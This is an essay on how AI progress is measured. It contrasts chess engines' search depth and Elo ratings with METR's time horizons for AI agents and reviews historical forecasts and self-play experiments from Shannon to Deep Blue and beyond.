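# Search depth, ratings and time horizons: what game engines show about measuring AI progress

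## What search depth, ratings and time horizons measure

Chess engines and Go programs are computer programs that choose moves in those board games. For about seventy years people have measured them in two ways. Search depth is the number of moves a program looks ahead before it chooses one. A rating is a number that summarises how often a program wins, and against whom. Since 2025 the leading measure of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, has been the time horizon. It scores a model by how long a human expert takes to do the tasks it can complete.

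Game programs have a far longer record than AI agents, so they are useful for studying how a measure of progress behaves over decades. But looking far ahead and completing long tasks are different things, even though they sound alike, so any comparison has to start from exact definitions.

### Game trees and minimax

A chess game tree consists of a position, every legal move from it, every reply to each of those moves, and so on. The current position is the root, and the positions where the tree stops are the leaves. Chess players usually count a move by White and Black's reply as one move. Programmers use a smaller unit, the ply, which is one move by one player. A four-ply search therefore covers two moves by each side.

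A computer can follow every branch of tic-tac-toe to the end of the game, but it can't do this in chess. A chess program therefore stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to assign a number to each position it has reached. Classical engines used a weighted sum, h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ, where each f is a feature of the position (material, mobility, king safety) and each c is its weight. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen.

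An engine's evaluation of a position is closely related to how human games turn out. Regan scored positions from human games with the engine Stockfish 7 and compared the scores with the points the players went on to earn. The relation followed an S-shaped curve almost perfectly, both for players rated around 2600 and for players rated in the 1600s.

Minimax is the rule for carrying scores from the leaves back to the root. Max is the program's side and Min is the opponent. Max plays for a high score and Min for a low one, each assuming that the other plays well. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, illustrates the rule with a small tree two plies deep. Max has three moves, here labelled A, B and C, and Min has three replies to each.

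| Max's move | Scores after Min's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Min will pick the lowest score in whichever row Max chooses. Moves A and C could each lead to a 6, but a competent opponent will limit Max to 1 after either move. Max therefore plays B, and the value of the whole tree is 2. In a deeper tree the same two operations alternate, with a maximum taken at Max's turns and a minimum at Min's.

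Search and evaluation make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a queen has just captured a defended pawn. An evaluation function that counts material scores the position as a pawn won, and only a search one ply deeper reveals that the queen is lost. Search without an evaluation function would have to run to the end of the game before it produced a score.

Deeper search usually gives better moves, but this has been observed in particular games, not proved in general. *Research & Re-Search* (Plaat, 1996), a doctoral thesis on search algorithms, explains that minimax works well because a position's score usually correlates with the scores of the positions one ply later. Where that correlation is weak, searching deeper helps little. Taking maxima and minima does not average out errors in the leaf scores and can amplify them, an effect researchers call pathology. It seldom appears in practice,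 but it means that how much an extra ply helps depends on the game and the evaluation function, so researchers have to measure it.

### Alpha–beta search

Minimax is limited by how quickly the number of positions grows with search depth. If every position offers b moves, a search to depth d has b^d leaves, and in chess b is about 35. Plaat's thesis gives the example of a machine that evaluates a million positions per second, which was fast in 1996. At the standard tournament rate of 40 moves in two hours, it has 180 seconds per move, enough for 180 million positions. Since 35^5 is about 53 million and 35^6 is about 1.8 billion, the machine can search five plies but falls well short of six.

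Alpha–beta search finds the same value as minimax with less work. It tracks alpha, the score Max can already guarantee, and beta, the score Min can already hold Max to. The program abandons a branch once that branch can no longer produce a score between the two.

The small tree above contains one such case. After searching A and B, Max can be sure of 2. The first reply to C scores 1, so Min can hold C to 1 or less, and C can't beat B whatever the other two replies are worth. The program skips those replies and evaluates seven leaves instead of nine. If it had searched B first, and then started with the reply worth 1 under both A and C, it would have evaluated only five leaves, three for B and one each for A and C.

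Five is the minimum for this tree, and the reason explains why the saving in chess is so large. To establish the value of a position, a program has to show two things. It must show that Max can get at least that much, which takes one good move at each of Max's turns and every possible reply by Min. It must also show that Max can't get more, which takes every move by Max and one good reply to each. In either half of the proof the tree multiplies by b only at every other ply. The exponent is therefore about d/2 instead of d, and the exact number of leaves in a uniform tree is

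b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down, and the 1 comes off because the two halves share a leaf. For b = 3 and d = 2 this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Several people seem to have hit on the method independently in the 1950s. The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that no algorithm can establish the minimax value of such a tree with fewer leaves.

In chess, a full ten-ply search has 35^10 leaves, or about 2.8 million billion. A machine that examines a million leaves a second would take 87 years to finish it. Alpha–beta at its best needs about 105 million leaves, which the same machine finishes in under two minutes. The method roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time.

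That is the best case, and it requires the program to try the best move first. If it tries moves in the worst order, alpha–beta saves nothing. Programs get close to the best case by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, each time starting with the best move from the previous search. The shallower searches add little computation because the last search is much larger. In strong programs, according to Plaat's textbook, the first move tried is the best in more than 90% of positions.

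An engine's effective branching factor is the factor by which its work grows when it searches one ply deeper. For alpha–beta at its best in chess, this is the square root of 35, or about 6, so a computer six times as fast can search one ply deeper in the same time. Depth was attractive as a measure in large part because an engineer who knew the speed of next year's hardware could use this factor to calculate, without playing any games, how deep next year's program would search.

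However, the depth an engine reports is only nominal. Engines cut short lines that look unpromising (pruning) and extend others, such as a series of captures, so some lines may be searched much less deeply than the reported figure and others much more deeply. Engines also count depth differently. Rybka 3, a champion engine of its day, treated its bottom four levels of search as a unit, so Regan estimated that its reported depth of 10 compared best with 13 or 14 on other engines.

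### Elo ratings

A rating ignores all of this machinery and looks only at results. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. In its modern form, if players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. An expected score of 0.75 can mean winning three games in four and losing the other, or winning half and drawing half.

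When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half. When A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and P = 1/1.316, or 76%. The same calculation gives 64% for a gap of 100 points and 91% for a gap of 400. The formula can also be inverted, so a score of P in a long match implies a gap of 400 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P)) points. Experimenters use the inverted formula to measure the benefit of deeper search in Elo points, by playing two copies of one engine against each other with one searching deeper than the other.

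The same model has an older form, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each player a strength s = 10^(R/400). Then

P = s_A / (s_A + s_B),

and the odds in favour of A are simply the ratio of the two strengths.

| Rating gap | Ratio of strengths | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

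The Bradley–Terry form makes it easier to see that the system assumes one number per player is enough to predict results. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, the ratios multiply (3.16 × 3.16 = 10) and the model predicts a score of 91% for A against C, even if the two have never met. This is an approximation, since A's style may happen to suit C, and errors in the ratings also distort the forecast. Regan notes that human players with a 200-point advantage actually score a little under 75%.

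Ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating leaves every gap, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. In the Bradley–Terry form, this multiplies every strength by about 316, which cancels out of the ratio. So under this model, a player rated 3000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1500.

A rating is therefore also relative to a pool of opponents. If two groups of players never meet, their results can't determine how far apart the groups are, so whoever publishes the ratings has to choose the gap. As Regan points out, games between chess engines do not connect to the human rating system. The notable matches between people and computers under tournament conditions add up to only a few hundred games over forty years. An engine's rating may therefore place it very precisely among other engines but give little information about how it would score against a human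 grandmaster.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If the horizon is two hours, METR expects the model to succeed on about half its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

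The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, rejects that reading and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, excludes AIs' completion times from the calculation. The horizon also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans, because the analysis is based on successes and failures and nothing in it corresponds to a ply. METR also doesn't add short tasks together to make a long one, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand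 times.

A time horizon is more like a rating than a search depth. Elo's formula converts the rating gap between two players into an expected score along an S-shaped curve. METR fits the same kind of curve, with tasks in place of opponents. Nguyen and Fithian describe the method as an application of item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Such ability scales normally have arbitrary units, as Elo ratings do. METR tied its scale to a measure from outside the test, human working time. This gives the scale a unit that anyone can understand, but the result still depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

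### Process, outcome and discontinuity

Search depth describes a process inside the system. A rating describes the system's results against opponents, and a time horizon describes its results on tasks measured by how long they take people.

The difference matters because search depth and playing strength can move in opposite directions. If a programmer prunes too aggressively, the engine's nominal depth increases, but it overlooks good replies and loses more games. Improving the evaluation function may slow the engine enough to lose a ply, yet help it win more. A rating measures the net effect of either change, but it doesn't show what caused that effect and can't be calculated in advance from processor speed, as depth roughly can.

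A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its size is the difference between the new value and the value the trend predicted for that date, divided by the trend's yearly gain. For example, if the best programs had been gaining 50 Elo points a year and a new one arrives 200 points above the trend, the discontinuity is four years.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model with four times the horizon that trend predicts would be two doublings early, which is a discontinuity of about fourteen months, or 1.2 years.

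Jumps in plies, Elo points and hours have no common unit, but they can be compared by converting each into years of progress at the earlier rate. The result depends heavily on that rate. The same 200 points would equal twenty years of progress in a field that had been gaining only 10 points a year, so a large discontinuity may reflect either a great advance or a modest one after a long stagnation. If the earlier data are noisy or cover only a short period, the figure can be nearly meaningless.

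How best to measure the capability of AI agents is unresolved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Capability has a fairly clear meaning in chess and Go, where a better program wins more games. We can therefore ask which kind of measure tracked capability in game engines, and for how long.

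## Search depth as a forecast of strength, 1950 to 1997

### Shannon's two strategies

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a move. A type A program follows every legal move to the same fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches and works back by minimax. A type B program follows only selected moves, but follows them further, and scores a position only once the captures and checks have died down.

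Shannon expected type A to be both slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side lead to roughly a billion positions. A machine that scored one position every microsecond, a speed Shannon considered very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes per move. It would search only six plies ahead and might stop halfway through an exchange of queens. Human masters seemed to examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to analyse positions aloud, and in one case that Shannon cites, the master looked at 16 lines and 44 positions.

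Type B therefore also needed a test for unstable positions, so that the program would keep searching until the position settled, and a filter to select which moves to examine. The filter rated checks and captures highly and became stricter further down each line.

The first programs seemed to support Shannon's view. According to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a type A program at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to search four plies on a six-by-six board and could beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies on a full board in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

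Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that programs had gained almost nothing in strength between 1968 and 1973. The best of them searched about five plies, and none could keep a rating above the class just below that of the median tournament player. Berliner took this as a sign that the standard design was close to its limit. His own program, CAPS-II, considered very few moves per position and regularly searched ten plies deep. It solved tactical problems that other programs could not, but it did not play a good complete game.

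The limit turned out to be much further off than Berliner thought. One reason is that Shannon's arithmetic had left out alpha–beta. For six plies and 30 moves per position, alpha–beta's best case is 30³ + 30³ − 1, or 53,999 positions, which Shannon's hypothetical machine would search in about a twentieth of a second. Computers also kept getting faster, and programmers added hash tables, which store positions already searched so that the program doesn't search them again when it reaches them by another route.

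The other reason is that selection was risky. Shannon had warned that a screen must not throw out moves that merely look bad, since a piece left open to capture is sometimes bait, but this was very hard to get right in practice. The program Cray Blitz began as a selective searcher, but its programmers gave up selection when they got a faster computer, because the time saved was often not worth the risk. *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) reports this and also describes the playoff for the 1980 world computer championship, in which Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, convincingly beat a program called Chaos. It calls Belle's win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge.

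Northwestern University's Chess 4.0 and its successors dominated computer chess in the 1970s. They gained rating points with each new generation of computers and passed 2000 in 1979. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers of that decade found an almost linear relation between depth and rating, with each extra ply worth about 200 points. Like Shannon's type A, these programs searched every move to a fixed depth, but they also used his test for unstable positions, which they needed.

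### The horizon effect

A program that stops at a fixed depth can make a blunder that Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the horizon effect. The program faces a loss it can't avoid, finds a move that delays the loss beyond the last ply it searches, and scores the position as if the loss had gone away.

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, works through a position from Berliner's thesis. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black's neighbouring pawn advances to c4 and traps it. Any human player can tell that the bishop is lost. Suppose a program searches this position to three plies and then follows up any captures.

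1. It tries the retreat to b3. Black advances the pawn to c4, and White has one ply left. The bishop can take the pawn, but the capture search finds that Black takes back. The program scores this line as a bishop lost for a pawn.
2. It tries pushing a pawn to e5, which attacks a black knight. Black captures the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. Those are the three plies. Black's next move would be the pawn advance that traps the bishop, but that isn't a capture, so the program never examines it. It scores this line as one pawn lost and the bishop safe.
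3. It checks whether Black could simply take the bishop after the pawn push. White would take the knight in return, leaving material level.
4. It therefore plays the pawn push. Black captures, and the bishop is in exactly the same trouble as before.
5. On the next move the program searches again and finds another delay. It gives up a rook for a less valuable piece, because Black's recapture again pushes the trapping move past the third ply.

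White is now down a pawn and the difference between a rook and a minor piece, and the bishop is still lost.

Programmers had two main remedies besides searching deeper. The first was quiescence search, the capture search in the example, which continues beyond the fixed depth until no captures are pending. It catches exchanges that the fixed depth would cut off halfway, such as a queen's capture of a defended pawn. It misses the trapped bishop because the decisive move there isn't a capture. A five-ply search would find the bishop's loss after one delaying exchange, but not after two in a row.

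The second remedy was to extend the search along particular lines. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University who later designed the chips for Deep Blue, proposed singular extensions, which search a line further when one reply is clearly better than all the others. This works well when a piece is trapped, because the defender has fewer and fewer good replies until only one is left. Deep Blue used a more elaborate scheme, described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). The program gave a forcing move and its forced reply credit in fractions of a ply, and it searched a line more deeply once the line had built up enough credit. Even then, the handover from Deep Blue's software search to the search on its chips could cause horizon effects.

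With such extensions, a machine of the 1990s that searched every move to 12 plies might follow a few lines to 40.

### Belle against itself

The 1970s figure of 200 points per ply came from different programs playing different opponents on different computers. Ken Thompson, the Bell Laboratories computer scientist who built Belle with Joe Condon, measured the effect more cleanly by having Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the designs and average results.

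| | First experiment, 1982 | Second experiment, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Depths | 3 to 8 plies | 4 to 9 plies |
| Pairings | each version against the next deeper one | every version against every other |
| Games per match | 20 | 20 |
| Games in total | 100 | 300 |
| Average gain per ply | 246 Elo | 217 Elo |

The gains in the first experiment varied from step to step. The four-ply version beat the three-ply version by 16 points to 4, which implies a gap of about 240 Elo. The five-ply version beat the four-ply version by 14½ to 5½, or about 170 Elo. The average over all five steps was 246, so the last three must have averaged about 275. The gains from six to eight plies were therefore, if anything, larger than the early ones, and these results gave no reason to predict a slowdown.

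Condon and Thompson compared the results of their second experiment with a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Monty Newborn, who had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, it is equivalent to about two and a half doublings and should add some 250 points. Over the range they tested, ratings grew more slowly than that. Heinz finds slight hints of the slowdown from six plies onwards, while Regan places its start beyond depth 7.

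Twenty games are too few to show whether the gain per ply changes with depth. For the match that ended 14½ to 5½, the usual 95% confidence interval around the score runs from 53% to 92%, which corresponds to anything between 20 and 430 Elo points. A real decline from 250 points per ply to 150, or a real increase, could easily go undetected in matches of this length. Heinz concludes that neither Belle experiment supports a confident estimate of the gain at any particular step.

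But the experiments do support the weaker claim that Belle played better when it searched deeper. An average gain of 246 points means that the deeper version scored about 80%, and chance can't explain that over 100 games. It remained unclear how much deeper search helped, and whether the benefit was shrinking, until later experimenters played thousands of games.

In an oral history recorded in 2005, Thompson described the curve as asymptotic, but said Belle had been on the steep part, where you couldn't tell where it would level off. He also recalled a rough estimate from the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be good enough to compete for the world title, though perhaps not to win it. That was a very good forecast if he remembered it accurately, but he was speaking eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and hindsight may have shaped his memory.

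At the time, 12 or 13 plies sounded extreme. *Limitations of brute-force programs*, posted by the programmer of the earlier chess program TECH under the name jim (1981), put TECH's theoretical limit at about 13 plies, which would take some 400,000 processors working in parallel.

### The 3400 forecast and Deep Blue

By 1990 the strongest chess machine was Deep Thought, which Hsu and fellow graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon. It examined 750,000 positions per second and had a United States rating of 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. Its performance rating since reaching that speed was above 2600. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had easily won both games of an exhibition match against it in 1989.

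Most of the team had moved to IBM to build a successor, and Hsu and colleagues estimated in *Scientific American* how strong it might be. The new machine would examine more than a billion positions per second, over a thousand times as many as Deep Thought, and search 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines. If the observed relation between speed and strength held, it would have a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. It might beat the champion as soon as 1992.

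If each ply takes six times as much work, a thousandfold increase in speed adds just under four plies, or about 800 points at 200 points per ply. This is somewhat less than the roughly 1,000 points that Newborn's rule would have added for the same increase.

Alliot (1990) started a Usenet discussion titled *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, in which one message passed on a French chess writer's objection to the article. The writer asked why it spoke only of a serious challenge to the champion, when a 3400 player should beat a 2800 player by about 24 to 1 in a match of 25 games. Hsu answered that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious.

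The successor, Deep Blue, took until 1996 to reach Kasparov, and it was slower than planned.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue, February 1996 | Deep Blue, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | over 1 billion | 50–100 million | 126 million on average |
| Depth for all moves | 14–15 plies | up to 12 plies | 12.2 plies on average |
| Longest lines | 30–60 plies | | about 40 plies |
| Strength | 3400 | lost to Kasparov 2–4 | beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |

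The forecast of depth was fairly accurate. Campbell and colleagues estimate that Deep Blue's extensions reduced its full-width search by about two plies. Without them, it would have searched about 14 plies in 1997, at an eighth of the planned speed.

The forecast of strength did much worse, and slower hardware explains only part of the gap. Starting from 2600 for Deep Thought and applying the same 200 points per ply to the speeds Deep Blue actually reached gives roughly 3100 for the 1996 machine and 3170 for the 1997 one. If we rate Kasparov at 2800, the two machines together should have scored about 10½ points out of 12 against him, but they scored 5½. Although twelve games are a small sample, the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 180 points above Kasparov, well short of the predicted 300 or more.

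In an interview after the first match, Horgan asked the team why its prediction, which he put at 3,200, had failed (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, 1996). Murray Campbell replied that they had never predicted such a rating for themselves and had hedged the statement carefully. Chung-Jen Tan, the project's manager, said they had aimed for around 2,800 in the match. That is a fair description of how Deep Blue played, but it is 600 points below the 3,400 given in the earlier article.

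After the 1996 match, the team, which had the most search power in the world, more than doubled the number of chips. But they judged the search good enough already and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. The new chip recognised over 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400, and many of the additions addressed specific problems from the 1996 games. Going from 75 million positions per second, the middle of the 1996 range, to 126 million adds only about 60 points on the old line. Six games a year are too few to show how much the new evaluation added.

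### Depth predicted the order better than the gain

People meant two different things when they said that depth predicted strength. One is that a program that searches deeper will usually beat a shallower one. The other is that each ply adds a known number of rating points, so you can calculate a machine's strength before it is built.

The first claim held up well throughout this period. It held within Belle, where nothing else varied, and mostly held between machines too. Deep Thought won all five of its games at the 1989 world computer championship with several times the speed of Cray Blitz or Hitech, Berliner's machine at Carnegie Mellon. But six months later it lost a game to the commercial program Mephisto. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue entered the world computer championship with 14 chess processors, each searching about 400,000 positions per second, according to ICGA's *Deep Thought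 (Chess)*. It lost to Fritz, another commercial program, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. These were single games, though, and a player rated 200 points higher still drops about a quarter of the points.

Hitech is a more serious exception. In a 1990 message that Hsu (1990) quoted in order to answer it, Berliner pointed out that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 with no increase in hardware speed. At 200 points per ply, that gain is worth more than one ply, so depth could reliably rank two programs only if their other parts were similar or the difference in depth was large.

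The second claim was useful from the mid-1970s to Deep Thought, because the 200-point line roughly predicted each faster machine's rating. In a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan discusses, ratings rise almost linearly with depth up to an improved Deep Thought, near 2700 at 11 plies. Deep Blue is well below the line, at 13 plies and between 2700 and 2750.

Regan also rated the machines by using a later engine to judge the quality of their moves. On that measure, Deep Thought played at about 2780 in its best-known tournament, at Long Beach in 1988. Deep Blue played at about 2915 in the 1996 match and 2850 in 1997. The margins of error are around plus or minus 200 points, and the method loses resolution somewhere below 3100. These ratings are therefore too imprecise to show the size of the gain, but they make an improvement of 500 points look unlikely.

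One possible reason the line bends there is diminishing returns, of which there were hints in the second Belle experiment. Another is that the opponents made fewer tactical mistakes. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, argued in 1993 that computers were beating people through tactics, even from badly weakened positions. Searching an extra ply finds more of the opponent's tactical mistakes, which helps a lot against players who make many of them. Hyatt had not seen Kasparov fall for such tactics and didn't expect to. If he was right, the gain of 200 points per ply depended partly on the human opponents' mistakes, and there was no reason to expect the same gain against the very best players. Both explanations could be true, and a dozen games against one player aren't enough to distinguish them.

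In 1990, after a series of self-play experiments, Berliner's group wrote that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from deeper search. They predicted that extending the search without adding knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. That forecast was too pessimistic, as Berliner's had been in 1974. Regan concludes that Deep Blue fell between the two predictions.

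### When would a computer win the title?

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the earliest well-known forecast, predicting that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They did not base it on a trend. Marsland and Schaeffer attribute the mistake to grossly underestimating how complex human thought is.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, although the program won one game, which *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, lists as the first win by a computer over a master. No computer beat Levy in a match until December 1989, when Deep Thought won 4–0.

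By then, forecasters had ratings to extrapolate. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a Usenet discussion (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), reports several forecasts from a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. In 1986 Levy extended a line through the best programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it reached world championship level in 1994. At the 1989 world computer championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave their own estimates.

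| Forecast | Made in | Year given | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | by 1968 | 29 years early |
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey mean, leaving out "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own estimate | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
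| Hyatt, revised from 2000 | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Levy's trend line was a far better forecast than his own judgement. Hyatt, too, moved away from the right answer as he learned more about the problem. He had spent a couple of years on how to evaluate a lone advanced pawn, which can be a strength or a liability, and had come to think that the solution was further off than most people supposed. He was probably right about the difficulty, but Deep Blue won without a general solution to such problems.

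Levy's line plotted ratings against calendar years and left out search depth, so it reflected every source of progress, including better evaluation, better programming and faster computers. The Deep Thought team predicted strength from speed, and had to guess separately when the hardware would be ready. Both estimates were wrong, and the errors partly offset each other. The machine came five years late and fell far short of a 3400 rating, but Deep Blue still won a close match because it needed much less than that.

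The last column of the table also depends on what counts as winning the title. Deep Blue won one six-game match by a single point. Some participants in the 1993 discussion had a higher standard in mind, either winning a long match or having a rating clearly above the champion's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the rating milestone to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. That date is approximate because engine lists are only loosely connected to human ratings. If 2006 is the right year, the survey mean was off by one year and Levy's trend line by twelve.

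## Experiments on the value of an extra ply, 1985 to 2013

Researchers used two methods without human opponents to test whether deeper search had diminishing returns. One was the self-play match, which Thompson had used with Belle, where a program searching to depth d + 1 plays itself searching to depth d. The other was the go-deep experiment, which needs no games. The program searches a fixed set of positions to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and the experimenter counts how often its preferred move changes from one depth to the next.

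Go-deep experiments take far less computation than self-play matches. A match needs a new search for every move of every game, whereas a single 14-ply search of a position yields a data point for every depth along the way. The experiments count how often an extra ply changes the chosen move, because the ply can only affect a game if it does. But a changed move isn't always a better one, so the count needs some link to playing strength.

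### Newborn's hypothesis

Monty Newborn proposed such a link in 1985, after following Belle's choices on 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies. Heinz reports that the rate of new best moves correlated closely with Thompson's self-play results for the same machine. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, give the hypothesis as a formula:

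RI(d + 1) = RI(d) × BC(d + 1) / BC(d).

Here BC(d) is the share of positions in which the best move at depth d differs from the one at depth d − 1, and RI(d) is the rating gained by going from d − 1 to d. If the ninth ply changes the move in 20% of positions and adds 150 rating points, and the tenth changes it in 16%, the tenth should add 120. If BC(d) stays constant as depth increases, the rating gain per ply also stays constant.

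Hyatt and Newborn (1997) tested this at greater depths, running Hyatt's program Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions. From 9 plies to 14, Crafty found a new best move about 15% to 17% of the time, and the rate hardly declined. They concluded that even deeper searches could be expected to bring significant improvement.

Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with another program, DarkThought, and got much the same result. At 11 to 14 plies, new best moves still appeared in 16% of searches on average. The only hint of a decline was a drop to 13.7% at the fourteenth ply, and when Heinz later ran DarkThought to 16 plies, the rate was still roughly 15%.

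Heinz also objected to the formula because a program that kept switching between two equally good moves would have a high rate of change without playing any better. DarkThought therefore also recorded "fresh" best moves, meaning moves it had not ranked first at any earlier depth. These made up 30% to 50% of all new best moves, even in the deepest searches. This answers the most serious part of the objection, since the programs were still finding new moves, but it doesn't show how much better those moves were.

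The evidence for a level rate was also weaker than it looked. Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) used 343 test positions, which were Hyatt and Newborn's set with the duplicates removed. At that size, a measured rate of 16% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a slow decline from 17% to 14% could easily go undetected.

Steenhuisen (2005) used Crafty again, on a larger scale. Crafty searched one test set of 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies and the older positions to 20. This time the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

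### How much depends on the position and the program

Steenhuisen also found that the speed of the decline varied with the test set, which made go-deep experiments hard to compare. To explain this variation, Guid and Bratko had Crafty and the stronger engine Rybka search more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches at depths from 2 to 12 plies. They left out the first 12 moves of each game and sorted the positions by their score at 12 plies. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the last ply changed the best move.

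| Depth reached | Crafty, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Crafty, 2 or more ahead | Rybka, 0 to 1 pawn ahead | Rybka, 2 or more ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 12.2 |

The rate falls in every column. It is also clearly lower when one side is winning, except in the shallowest searches, so for any program, a test set with many one-sided positions will show fewer changes than a set of level ones.

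The stage of the game mattered too, though less. Among positions within half a pawn of equality, the rate at which Crafty changed its move fell from 36% to 25% before move 20, and from 36% to 19% after move 50. Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (1999) suggests a reason. In 130 mostly late positions, both Crafty and DarkThought changed their moves less often from 9 plies onwards, almost entirely because they stopped returning to the move they had preferred two plies earlier. They switched to moves they had not preferred before about as often as in other positions. Some of the faster decline in endgames may therefore come from less switching back and forth, which never improved the engines' ratings.

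Guid and Bratko also concluded that the returns from deeper search depend on the quality of the evaluation function. Rybka, which was rated more than 250 points higher than Crafty, changed its choice of move less often at every depth. A program that judges positions well will often pick the right move at a shallow depth, which leaves less for deeper search to correct. Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko had found in 2006, in endgames with few pieces, that the amount of knowledge in a program affected when diminishing returns set in. Guid and Bratko added a third engine, Shredder, in the journal version of their paper and drew the same conclusion.

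This is plausible, but the comparison between Crafty and Rybka is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two engines may not have counted plies in the same way. If Regan's estimate for Rybka 3 also holds for the earlier version that Guid and Bratko used, Rybka's rate at each depth should be compared with Crafty's rate three or four plies deeper. In the roughly level positions, a four-ply shift removes most of the difference. Rybka's rate at depth 8 was 22.9%, and Crafty's at depth 12 was 23.2%. In the winning positions, a gap of a few percentage points remains. So evaluation may well matter, but a good part of Rybka's apparent stability could come from how it counts plies.

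### Why self-play showed a straight line

Self-play experiments measured strength directly, and for 15 years they mostly failed to show diminishing returns. After Thompson's Belle experiments, several groups ran self-play experiments with other programs.

| Program | Year | Gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitech | 1990 | 195 | 16 |
| Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 1990 | 232 | 16 |
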